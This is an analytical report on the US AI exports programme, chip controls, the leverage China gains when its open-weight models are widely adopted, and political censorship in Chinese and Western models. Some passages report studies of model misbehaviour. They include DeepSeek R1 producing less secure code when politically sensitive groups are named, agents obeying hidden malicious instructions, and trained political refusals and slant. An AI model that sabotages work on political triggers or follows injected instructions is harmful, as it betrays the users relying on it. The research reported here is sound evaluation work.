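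### The American AI Exports Program

Washington also tries to attract buyers by offering them a complete American system. The Commerce Department invited companies to form groups for this purpose in April 2026, in International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package with five parts:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure;
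2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming.

Salesforce, a business software company, offers a typical package. It combines Salesforce's cloud system on American infrastructure, a data-management product and AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The government now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program because a presidential order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

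An American company must lead each consortium. Foreign companies may join unless they are from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or owners from such a country control them. The ban also covers subcontractors and local firms that install the system. The department presumes that the hardware meets its national-content standard if at least 51% of the value is American. It can make exceptions for a foreign company that supplies most of the hardware or the models, but only in packages for that company's own country.

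Open-weight models can be part of a package. The owner of a closed model must normally be at least 51% American, but an open model may have foreign owners if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. An American consortium could therefore offer Mistral's open models to Kenya, and perhaps Apertus too. It couldn't offer Qwen, however good or safe it was, because the call for proposals bars open models that Chinese companies "developed". It's unclear whether a version of Qwen adapted by an American company would qualify, since the call doesn't specify how much adaptation it would take for the model to no longer count as Chinese-developed.

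Most of the programme's conditions apply to sellers. Buyers take on obligations through export licences, which may limit who uses the chips and for what, and through their own contracts. The call for proposals restricts which models sellers include in the package, but it doesn't forbid buyers to download others later, although a contract could. A consortium that meets the conditions may get help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences and referrals for government finance, but it isn't guaranteed a licence or a loan. Officials judge the "national interest" without a fixed scoring formula, so a rejected company can't easily show that its product was better.

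The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) counted 78 applications in July. The U.S. Department of Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reported that 19 companies lead them. On 30 November, the department began accepting proposals for single deals, which must include only the parts that the customer wants.

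The November list named sellers but no customers. A week later the department announced an agreement with Qatar, though it didn't describe it as a sale under the programme. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), officials will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar accepted rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities, and American officials will monitor compliance.

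The Qatar agreement gives Washington more continuing control than an ordinary sale because American operators will run two thirds of the chips. It is harder to tell whether the exports programme will add much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A fair test would be sales to countries that were about to choose a Chinese supplier, but the programme is too new to have produced many.

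### How long control over chips can last

Chips are harder to replace than licences or hosting sites, because they can't be copied like files and only a few companies can make the best ones. Rented computing allows the quickest control, since the provider can end a customer's access the same day. A buyer that already owns chips can keep using them for years, unless governments adopt something like the remote safeguards Gomes proposes. Threatening to withhold chips therefore puts pressure on such a buyer slowly, mostly when it needs to expand or replace its machines.

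Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards were within about a year of the best models. If that gap holds, restrictions on data-centre chips can keep a particular ability from people without those chips for only about a year. The restrictions would hold back users of the largest models for longer, but would barely affect a health ministry that uses a model to translate letters.

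Control over the training of frontier models should last longer. Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a year by 2027 or 2028. Even if they succeed, each chip will probably still be slower than Nvidia's. Chan expects American controls to slow China in the near term but not stop it, and thinks they may speed up its chipmaking in the long run. Given these figures, the United States can probably count on a real advantage in training until about 2028, provided it limits smuggling and doesn't sell China the chips itself.

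## Whether wide adoption of a country's models gives it leverage

By most counts, Chinese models are now the most widely used open-weight models in the world. This popularity gives China leverage over a user only if losing the models would hurt the user, moving to another supplier would be expensive, and China can still withhold something the user needs.

Suppose a supplier's government threatens to cut off a foreign health ministry unless that country changes a policy. Giving in makes sense only if it is cheaper than both ways of refusing:

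cost of giving in < cost of doing without

cost of giving in < cost of switching

A supplier with millions of users may have no leverage over any of them if switching to another model would cost them less than giving in to its demands. Suppose giving in would cost a country the equivalent of $5 million, doing without the model $8 million, and switching $2 million. The country should refuse and switch. If switching would cost $10 million instead, it should give in.

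### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how countries use economic networks as weapons. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

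A company that hosts a model has both powers, and its government can order it to use them. The company loses both when users run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Many people who use open-weight models, however, pay another company to run them instead of downloading the files. OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, worked with 131 such hosts by late 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. If a Kenyan company uses a DeepSeek model through an American host, the host can read its queries and close its account, but DeepSeek can't do either. Hugging Face, where developers download models, is also American. Chinese models can therefore spread around the world through hubs that remain under American law. Beijing's main remaining power over these users is to withhold the next version.

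### What downloads and derivatives measure

No one has a complete record of who uses open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can run them privately. Download counts from Hugging Face are the most common substitute. The much-quoted figure that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads comes from the site's own report (Hugging Face, 2026). Other counts from the same site give quite different shares.

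| What the count includes | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of models in their first year | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| About 1,500 prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The first row comes from Meinhardt and colleagues and the second from The Decoder. The shares in the third are calculated from the download totals in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which are 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. China leads in every row, but its share more than triples when the count excludes older models and models that aren't language models.

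Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its Qwen family had passed 3 billion downloads, but TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had counted only 2.045 billion that year. Even the lower figure is far above the 418 million that Fortune (2026) reported for Google and the 227 million it reported for Meta.

Download counts measure requests for a model's file, rather than how much the model is used. A company that tests its software automatically may fetch the same model hundreds of times a day, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts once. Download counts also favour small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they track. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of OpenAI,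 Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led with 37.8 million downloads by May, against 6.1 million for the next model.

Adapting an existing model to make a derivative takes some work, but a count of Qwen's derivatives may still overstate dependence on Qwen because most of them are small. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, about half of what Alibaba claimed. The figure of more than 200,000 from earlier in the year included every model that carried a Qwen tag. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset compiled when Qwen had 134,553 derivatives, 94,320 were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. Only 28,908 were listed as fine-tuned models, fewer than the 32,433 based on Google's models. An adapter doesn't work on a different base model, but training a new one usually costs little.

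### Tokens, spending and surveys

Routing services such as OpenRouter record actual use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on its platform in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, adds that seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of the year's open-weight tokens, and for 87% in the last eight weeks. DeepSeek alone had 46%. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In late 2024, Chinese open models had accounted for as little as 1.2% of weekly use, according to an earlier study of the platform, *State of AI* (2026).

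Token counts overstate how many people use a model, because agents send it the same instructions and files repeatedly during a task. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests, so one busy coding project can use more tokens than a large office.

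Spending on OpenRouter is split nearly the other way, with closed models still taking almost three quarters. DeepSeek's models attract 31% of spending on open-weight models, or about 8% of all spending if both shares held over the same period, and some of that goes to other companies that host the models. Customers apparently still pay a large premium for closed models on some of their work. OpenRouter also says it isn't the whole market. Its figures leave out people who buy directly from a developer or run models privately, and its customers have chosen a service that makes changing models easy.

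Surveys of companies have found much less use of Chinese models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that Chinese open models made up roughly 1% of companies' use of language models through APIs. That figure is a year old and probably too low now. At the other extreme, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but investors see an unusual selection of start-ups.

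### Where the users are

If most users of Chinese models were in China, the models' popularity would give Beijing little power abroad. Download and token counts don't show where users are, but scientific papers usually do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Open-weight models appeared in 44% of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, and Qwen alone in 22%.

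Much of this use was in China. After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Twice as many papers in the second group, 18.5%, used other open-weight models. Scientists aren't typical users, but Hugging Face also finds that people tend to use models most in the region that made them.

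In a January 2026 report on AI diffusion, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also found that Africans used DeepSeek more than people in most other regions. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so many people there had few good alternatives.

Most of the use Microsoft measured was presumably of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers. Both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe apply to it. China may therefore have the most leverage where people use its hosted services and can't easily get American ones, and this leverage has little to do with open weights.

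### Dependence on the next version

The best argument that open-weight models create dependence is that people quickly want newer ones. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that use of models on Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, has a half-life of six weeks. Hugging Face similarly finds that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

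These figures include both people who move from one DeepSeek model to the next and people who leave DeepSeek altogether. Those who stay depend on DeepSeek to keep publishing models, but the departures show how easily it could lose them too.

A leading developer that falls behind can lose its users quickly. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-weight tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. By August, after the disappointing Llama 4, their share was zero. The count covers only the ten most used open models each month, so some people were still using Llama, but most of its large users on the platform had evidently switched to other models. A Chinese developer that withheld its next model would risk losing users in the same way.

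Beijing has more leverage than any one Chinese company because it can stop all of them from publishing models. A ministry that uses Chinese models would then have to turn to American or European ones, and the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Beijing would also find it hard to threaten just one country with the loss of a model. Anyone can download an open release, so Beijing could keep it from one government only by withholding it from everyone. It could threaten countries individually only if Chinese developers kept their best models closed and licensed or hosted them for each customer. A supplier therefore gives up much of its leverage by publishing a model, and may recover some of it if it stops publishing new ones.

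### Tools and chips built around one family

Users may also find it hard to switch models because their software, chips and staff all suit one family. Engineers who have spent two years adapting Qwen know its faults and have tests and tools that work with it. According to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has become "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt.

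Sharma thinks Chinese companies are trying to extend this kind of attachment to hardware. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual number format, which the company said suited the next generation of Chinese-made chips. If enough people use such models, chips that handle the format well become more attractive. Huawei has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan, in addition to its programme in sub-Saharan Africa.

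Most of this evidence shows what suppliers intend. If a foreign buyer chose Huawei's chips because the buyer's own software was built for DeepSeek, that would be evidence that users had become dependent. So far, open models have mostly depended on American hardware. Hugging Face reported in March that most of them were optimised for Nvidia's chips.

### Standards and goodwill

Just Security predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks of AI will have lasting influence over technical standards and trust. The best evidence on standards is that other developers have copied Chinese methods. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising large mixture-of-experts models and step-by-step reasoning in open models, and both are now normal in frontier models. But DeepSeek did not invent either technique and can't stop others from using them.

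A standard gives its owner more power when others need permission to use it. Companies with patents on a telecoms standard, such as Huawei, can charge everyone who builds equipment to it. The Apache 2.0 licence on many Qwen models gives up that power because it grants users a patent licence. The closest thing to a common standard for sending requests to a language model is OpenAI's format, which DeepSeek's own API also accepts. This makes switching easier, since a developer can often try another company's model by changing a few lines of code.

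Goodwill is harder to measure. DeepSeek's R1 became the most liked model on Hugging Face, but developers can admire a model without thinking better of the Chinese government. Officials in developing countries often give more practical reasons for choosing a model. Sharma quotes one view that they "always pick the cheapest one", and another, from Malaysia, that a Chinese open model is "something you can control". People who choose a model for its price or the control it gives them will probably switch if either gets worse. It would be evidence of goodwill if a government stayed with Chinese models when another country offered better ones on similar terms.

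### Governments and companies that built on Chinese models

Malaysia's retreat from its plan to run DeepSeek on Huawei chips is the clearest case in which pressure over AI seems to have changed a government's behaviour, and the pressure came from Washington. Malaysia could have kept DeepSeek's weights whatever Washington did, but it also needed American chips and good relations with the United States.

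Huawei opened cloud data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with them. Customers who use the model through Huawei's cloud are in a weaker position than those who download Qwen, because Huawei can see how they use it and cut off their access. Elsewhere in Africa, many national AI projects rely heavily on American cloud companies and grants, so they may run a Chinese model on an American cloud.

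Southeast Asian developers have been the most deliberate about keeping alternatives, using both American and Chinese base models. This duplicates some work, but their engineers already know how to use a replacement if one supplier stops releasing models.

Companies do much the same for commercial reasons. In October 2025, Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised as good, fast and cheap. But the agent used 13 models in all, including some from OpenAI and Google, so losing future versions of Qwen would have inconvenienced Airbnb without giving it a reason to change company policy.

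### Does a leading position compound?

Sharma replies that dependence is shallow only for now, because a supplier's position "compounds" if it lasts long enough. Each new user adds tools, adapted models and trained engineers, which attract more users and make it harder for earlier ones to leave. The digital loop that Luong describes, in which wide use leads to better models, would have a similar effect.

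The lead in new derivative models has changed hands twice in about two years, which suggests that leads do not compound strongly. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta had 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% in February 2026. Mistral and Meta each lost the lead despite having the tools, tutorials and experienced users that should have protected it.

Qwen may prove more durable. It had at least 40% of new derivatives every month from May 2025 to March 2026, and its monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December to 153.6 million in February, though a new release in February probably helped. But over the first seven months of 2026, it gained a steady 180 to 210 derivatives a day. That number should have risen if each derivative attracted more, so it looks more like developers are choosing Qwen out of habit than like its growth is compounding.

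Some people keep using an old model family for a long time. Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, though Meta had released few models in the previous year. But these users already had the files and were managing without new ones, so Meta could hardly have pressured them by threatening to withhold new models.

Users on OpenRouter move quickly when a cheaper model appears. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and accounted for 27.2% of tracked open-weight tokens in January. The average price of a token on the platform fell by 84% between January and November 2026, and OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. But OpenRouter's users are the most likely to switch, and a ministry with a fine-tuned model and a long approval process is less likely to do so.

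These figures show how often users switch models but not what switching costs, which depends mostly on how they use the model. A company that sends ordinary questions through an API has to change a setting and check the answers. A ministry that has fine-tuned a model must also repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests, and perhaps get legal approval again. Staff time is probably the largest expense and computing the smallest. A government could measure this by moving one working service from Qwen to an American or French model and recording the hours, the computing bill and any loss of accuracy. If it repeated this every year and the cost kept rising, Sharma's argument would be much stronger.

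### A threat that would settle the question

The most direct evidence of leverage would be a threat that worked. Suppose Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models and licensed them to governments one at a time. Beijing might then threaten to withhold the next version from a government unless it dropped a criticism of China or bought Chinese network equipment. If the government gave in, and its records showed that it did so to keep the model, adoption would have produced leverage. Researchers would still have to rule out Chinese loans, trade and investment as the cause. It would help to compare the country with a similar one that borrowed as much from China but used other models.

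If the government refused and moved to another model within a few months without much disruption, that would count heavily against the idea.

A milder test could come sooner, if Beijing delayed a major release under its proposed export rules. OpenRouter's figures would show within weeks whether developers waited or switched to other models. Governments would take longer to react, but their reaction would be more informative. If a ministry put off a project for a year to wait for the next Qwen, that would be stronger evidence of dependence than any number of downloads.

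## Whether a downloaded model carries its country's politics

Equal access to a model is less valuable if the model is politically biased. A school in Nairobi can download Qwen as freely as a school in Shanghai, but if Qwen's answers about Taiwan follow Beijing's position, the Nairobi school gets that position along with the software. How much this matters depends largely on whether the bias is in the weights or only in the developer's own service, and on whether users can remove it.

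### From training text to political answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and it absorbs the views that are common there. The Chinese state writes or approves a good deal of the Chinese text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of training text with about 730,000 articles that Chinese officials had scripted or approved. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political bodies, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

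To test how such text affects a model, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The effect was also strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A developer anywhere could therefore give a model some of Beijing's views by accident, by collecting training text from the internet.

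Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for producing similar ones. This teaches the model to be polite and to refuse to help build a bomb, and it works equally well for politics. If the examples respond to every question about the Tiananmen Square massacre with an apology instead of an answer, the model learns to do the same. A developer may choose such examples out of conviction, to avoid a scandal or because the law requires it.

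### The two governments' rules

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu treat them as an extension of the country's internet censorship, in which companies do the censoring and officials check their work. Under Article 4, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

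A technical standard issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the others. A company can't pass by refusing everything political, so it also has to teach the model acceptable answers.

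The rules cover services for the public in mainland China and don't mention weights that foreigners download. A company could train a separate model for the rest of the world, but publishing the one it already has is cheaper.

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and state uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the resulting contract terms may have to pay for replacing its model. The government's December 2025 guidance mostly calls for documentation from suppliers and a way for users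 to report bad answers.

The American order is much milder, since it does not require support for a ruling party and a company can ignore it by giving up federal customers. But its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the American left, and it gives no comparable example from the right. A supplier could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias.

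### Filters that stay behind

Much of what people call censorship in a Chinese chatbot happens outside the model. The company checks questions and answers with separate software that runs on its servers and isn't included with the weights. Users of DeepSeek's app have seen it begin an answer about Tiananmen and then delete the text. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and then erased the earlier conversation.

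| Kind of control | What the user notices | When the user runs the weights locally |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the company's service | A blocked question or a vanishing answer | It disappears |
| Refusal trained into the weights | An apology from the model itself | It remains until someone retrains the model |
| Slant trained into the weights | A fluent answer that favours one side or omits something | It remains, and the user may not notice it |

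In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) of the University of Waterloo compared DeepSeek's R1 on the company's own service with the same model on Amazon's cloud. They asked both 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and measured how far the answers strayed from those of other, mostly Western, models. The answers from DeepSeek's service stood out clearly, but those from Amazon's cloud did not. Neither set of answers stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

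The method can't show that R1's weights are free of censorship. It looks for consistent differences across many answers, so it could miss occasional refusals or a mild slant. When the security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no filter, the model still refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and sometimes that reasoning included a detailed plan for the software, but the model then replied only that it couldn't help.

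### The US government's tests

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives absolute rates for DeepSeek V3.1, which agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers on one set of questions.

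Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. So someone using the model in Spanish would have seen far less of the party line than someone using the same model in Chinese. Because the questions changed, these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's from September.

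CAISI has an interest in the results because it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as showing "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, which suggests that it isn't only trying to discredit their models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In 2025 it had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work, but in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it judged that a newer Chinese model was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting such attacks.

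CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers so that Z.ai's service could not affect the answers. That is the right way to test what users will get when they download the model. But neither the report on GLM-5.2 nor the one on V4 Pro includes a censorship score, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The American government's published figures on political content therefore describe models that are now about a year old.

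### Refusals in Chinese and English

In the most detailed academic comparison, Pan, at Stanford, and Xu, at Princeton, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. Pan and Xu own shares in several American technology companies but have no evident stake in the outcome.

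| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. The version of ChatGLM tested, which was the least censored of the Chinese models, dated from before the 2023 rules took effect. This is only weak evidence that the law matters, because it comes from one model with an academic background.

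Wrong answers may do more harm than refusals, because the user has less reason to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu used the companies' APIs, so their figures may include filters as well as trained refusals. Most of their models also date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten newer models and found a less clear difference between countries. They compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests.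 With only four models from each country, chance could easily have produced this result (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Any ranking of countries by refusals therefore depends heavily on which models researchers choose.

In one experiment, researchers asked each model for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. A request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China, a difference that general caution can't explain. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with criticism, even when the request was for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research had found that China's internet censors similarly tolerate complaints but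 suppress anything that might bring people together.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) casts some doubt on whether a model that won't discuss Tiananmen can still be perfectly good for writing software. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as that it was a bank based in Tibet. With 121 variations of each task and five attempts at each, it collected 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

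When prompts had no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. In relative terms it is about 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

Each variation had 250 answers, so the figure for Tibet represents 68 flawed answers. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of the 120 comparisons with the baseline, so the Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger because CrowdStrike also found significant increases for Falun Gong and Uyghurs, and chance increases would be unlikely to share a political theme. CrowdStrike sells security products and gains when customers worry about such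 flaws, so an independent repeat of the experiment on a current model would help.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended its model to write worse code when certain groups are mentioned. It suggests that training the model to treat those groups as bad may have led it to behave badly when they came up. If so, political training can damage work unrelated to politics, and users such as a bank in Lhasa or an exile group would suffer most.

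### American and European models by the same standard

CAISI's censorship test checks whether a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. It has no equivalent check for the U.S. government's narratives, so an American model that repeated them would score well. Methods that treat Chinese and American models alike find political slant in both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 by looking for patterns of internal activity that one model has and the other lacks. In Qwen they found a pattern tied to agreement with the Communist Party, and in Llama one tied to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When they strengthened the pattern in Llama, a balanced answer became a claim of American superiority. Llama did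 not make such claims without this intervention, whereas Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen without any intervention. Both researchers were working with Anthropic, which competes with Meta and Alibaba.

Closed American models also favour Beijing to some extent when people use them in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in English and Chinese. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. In a similar test with an AI judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. These tests compare languages, so they don't show that Claude is as favourable to Beijing as DeepSeek.

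Western companies also protect themselves. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked Meta's chatbot about Meta, its answers differed clearly from those of other models, but the answers from Llama 4, the open-weight model the chatbot runs on, did not. Like DeepSeek, Meta had apparently put much of the control in its chatbot service rather than in the downloadable model.

There is less evidence on European models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) covers refusals to answer questions about political figures. France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic, as did Qwen and DeepSeek, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of these refusals only stated that the model didn't recognise the person, which is better than making up biographical details.

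These results show that American and European models aren't necessarily neutral, but none shows anything in those models as systematic as the Chinese models' refusals.

### Retraining Chinese models

Within weeks of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions on topics that China censors. Its staff identified about 300 such topics, gathered 40,000 questions about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity called the result R1 1776 and reported that it scored about the same as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Microsoft released its own version in April 2025 and reported that it answered 99.3% of questions on blocked topics, more than twice the original's rate, with no loss of reasoning ability. Both companies wanted customers for their versions, but anyone can download the two models and repeat the tests.

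Quantization can partly undo the correction. In 2025, Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision but gave some party-line refusals again after quantization. A school that plans to run a quantized model needs to test that version.

Another approach is to distil a Chinese model into a different one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds small models for banks. CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, one about China and a similar one about something else. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's was that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

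Arbabi and Kerschbaum got the opposite result from CTGT. They trained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek and Claude, and the model became more evasive about China as the share of DeepSeek answers rose. The results probably differ because Arbabi and Kerschbaum deliberately included DeepSeek's answers to sensitive questions, whereas CTGT tested whether censorship would transfer indirectly. Developers who use a Chinese model to generate training examples can probably avoid most of the problem by leaving out its political answers.

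CTGT's test is weak evidence about ability. Its distilled models did well at financial reasoning, but they are much smaller than Moonshot's Kimi models and, unsurprisingly, scored far below them. The better evidence still comes from Perplexity and Microsoft, and it concerns a model from January 2025. Retraining a model with trillions of parameters would take far more computing power, which a school or small ministry doesn't have, so it would depend on a company or university to do the retraining.

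The drawback, Albergotti points out, is that people who can easily remove a model's censorship can also remove its safeguards against helping hackers. A few weeks of work can make Qwen better at teaching history or more likely to assist in a cyberattack.

### What outsiders can find, and what they can't

Slant is easier to find in open weights than in a hosted model. CrowdStrike could rule out filters because it had the raw file. Jiralerspong and Bricken could find the pattern behind Qwen's refusals and weaken it, after which the model gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen. A downloaded file also stays the same, so a ministry's test from March is still valid in June. Outsiders can question a hosted model, as Waight and colleagues did, but its provider can change the answers overnight. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, admitted that a change to the instructions for its chatbot Grok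 had steered it towards a particular political topic. Customers could complain or stop using Grok, but only xAI could reverse the change.

Neutral access to a model still has value when the model is partisan. The Nairobi school in our example would be unwise to teach Chinese history with an unmodified Qwen, but it could use the model for algebra with little risk. The school can also switch to a retrained version without asking Alibaba, whereas a customer of DeepSeek's hosted service has to accept whatever the company and its regulators decide.

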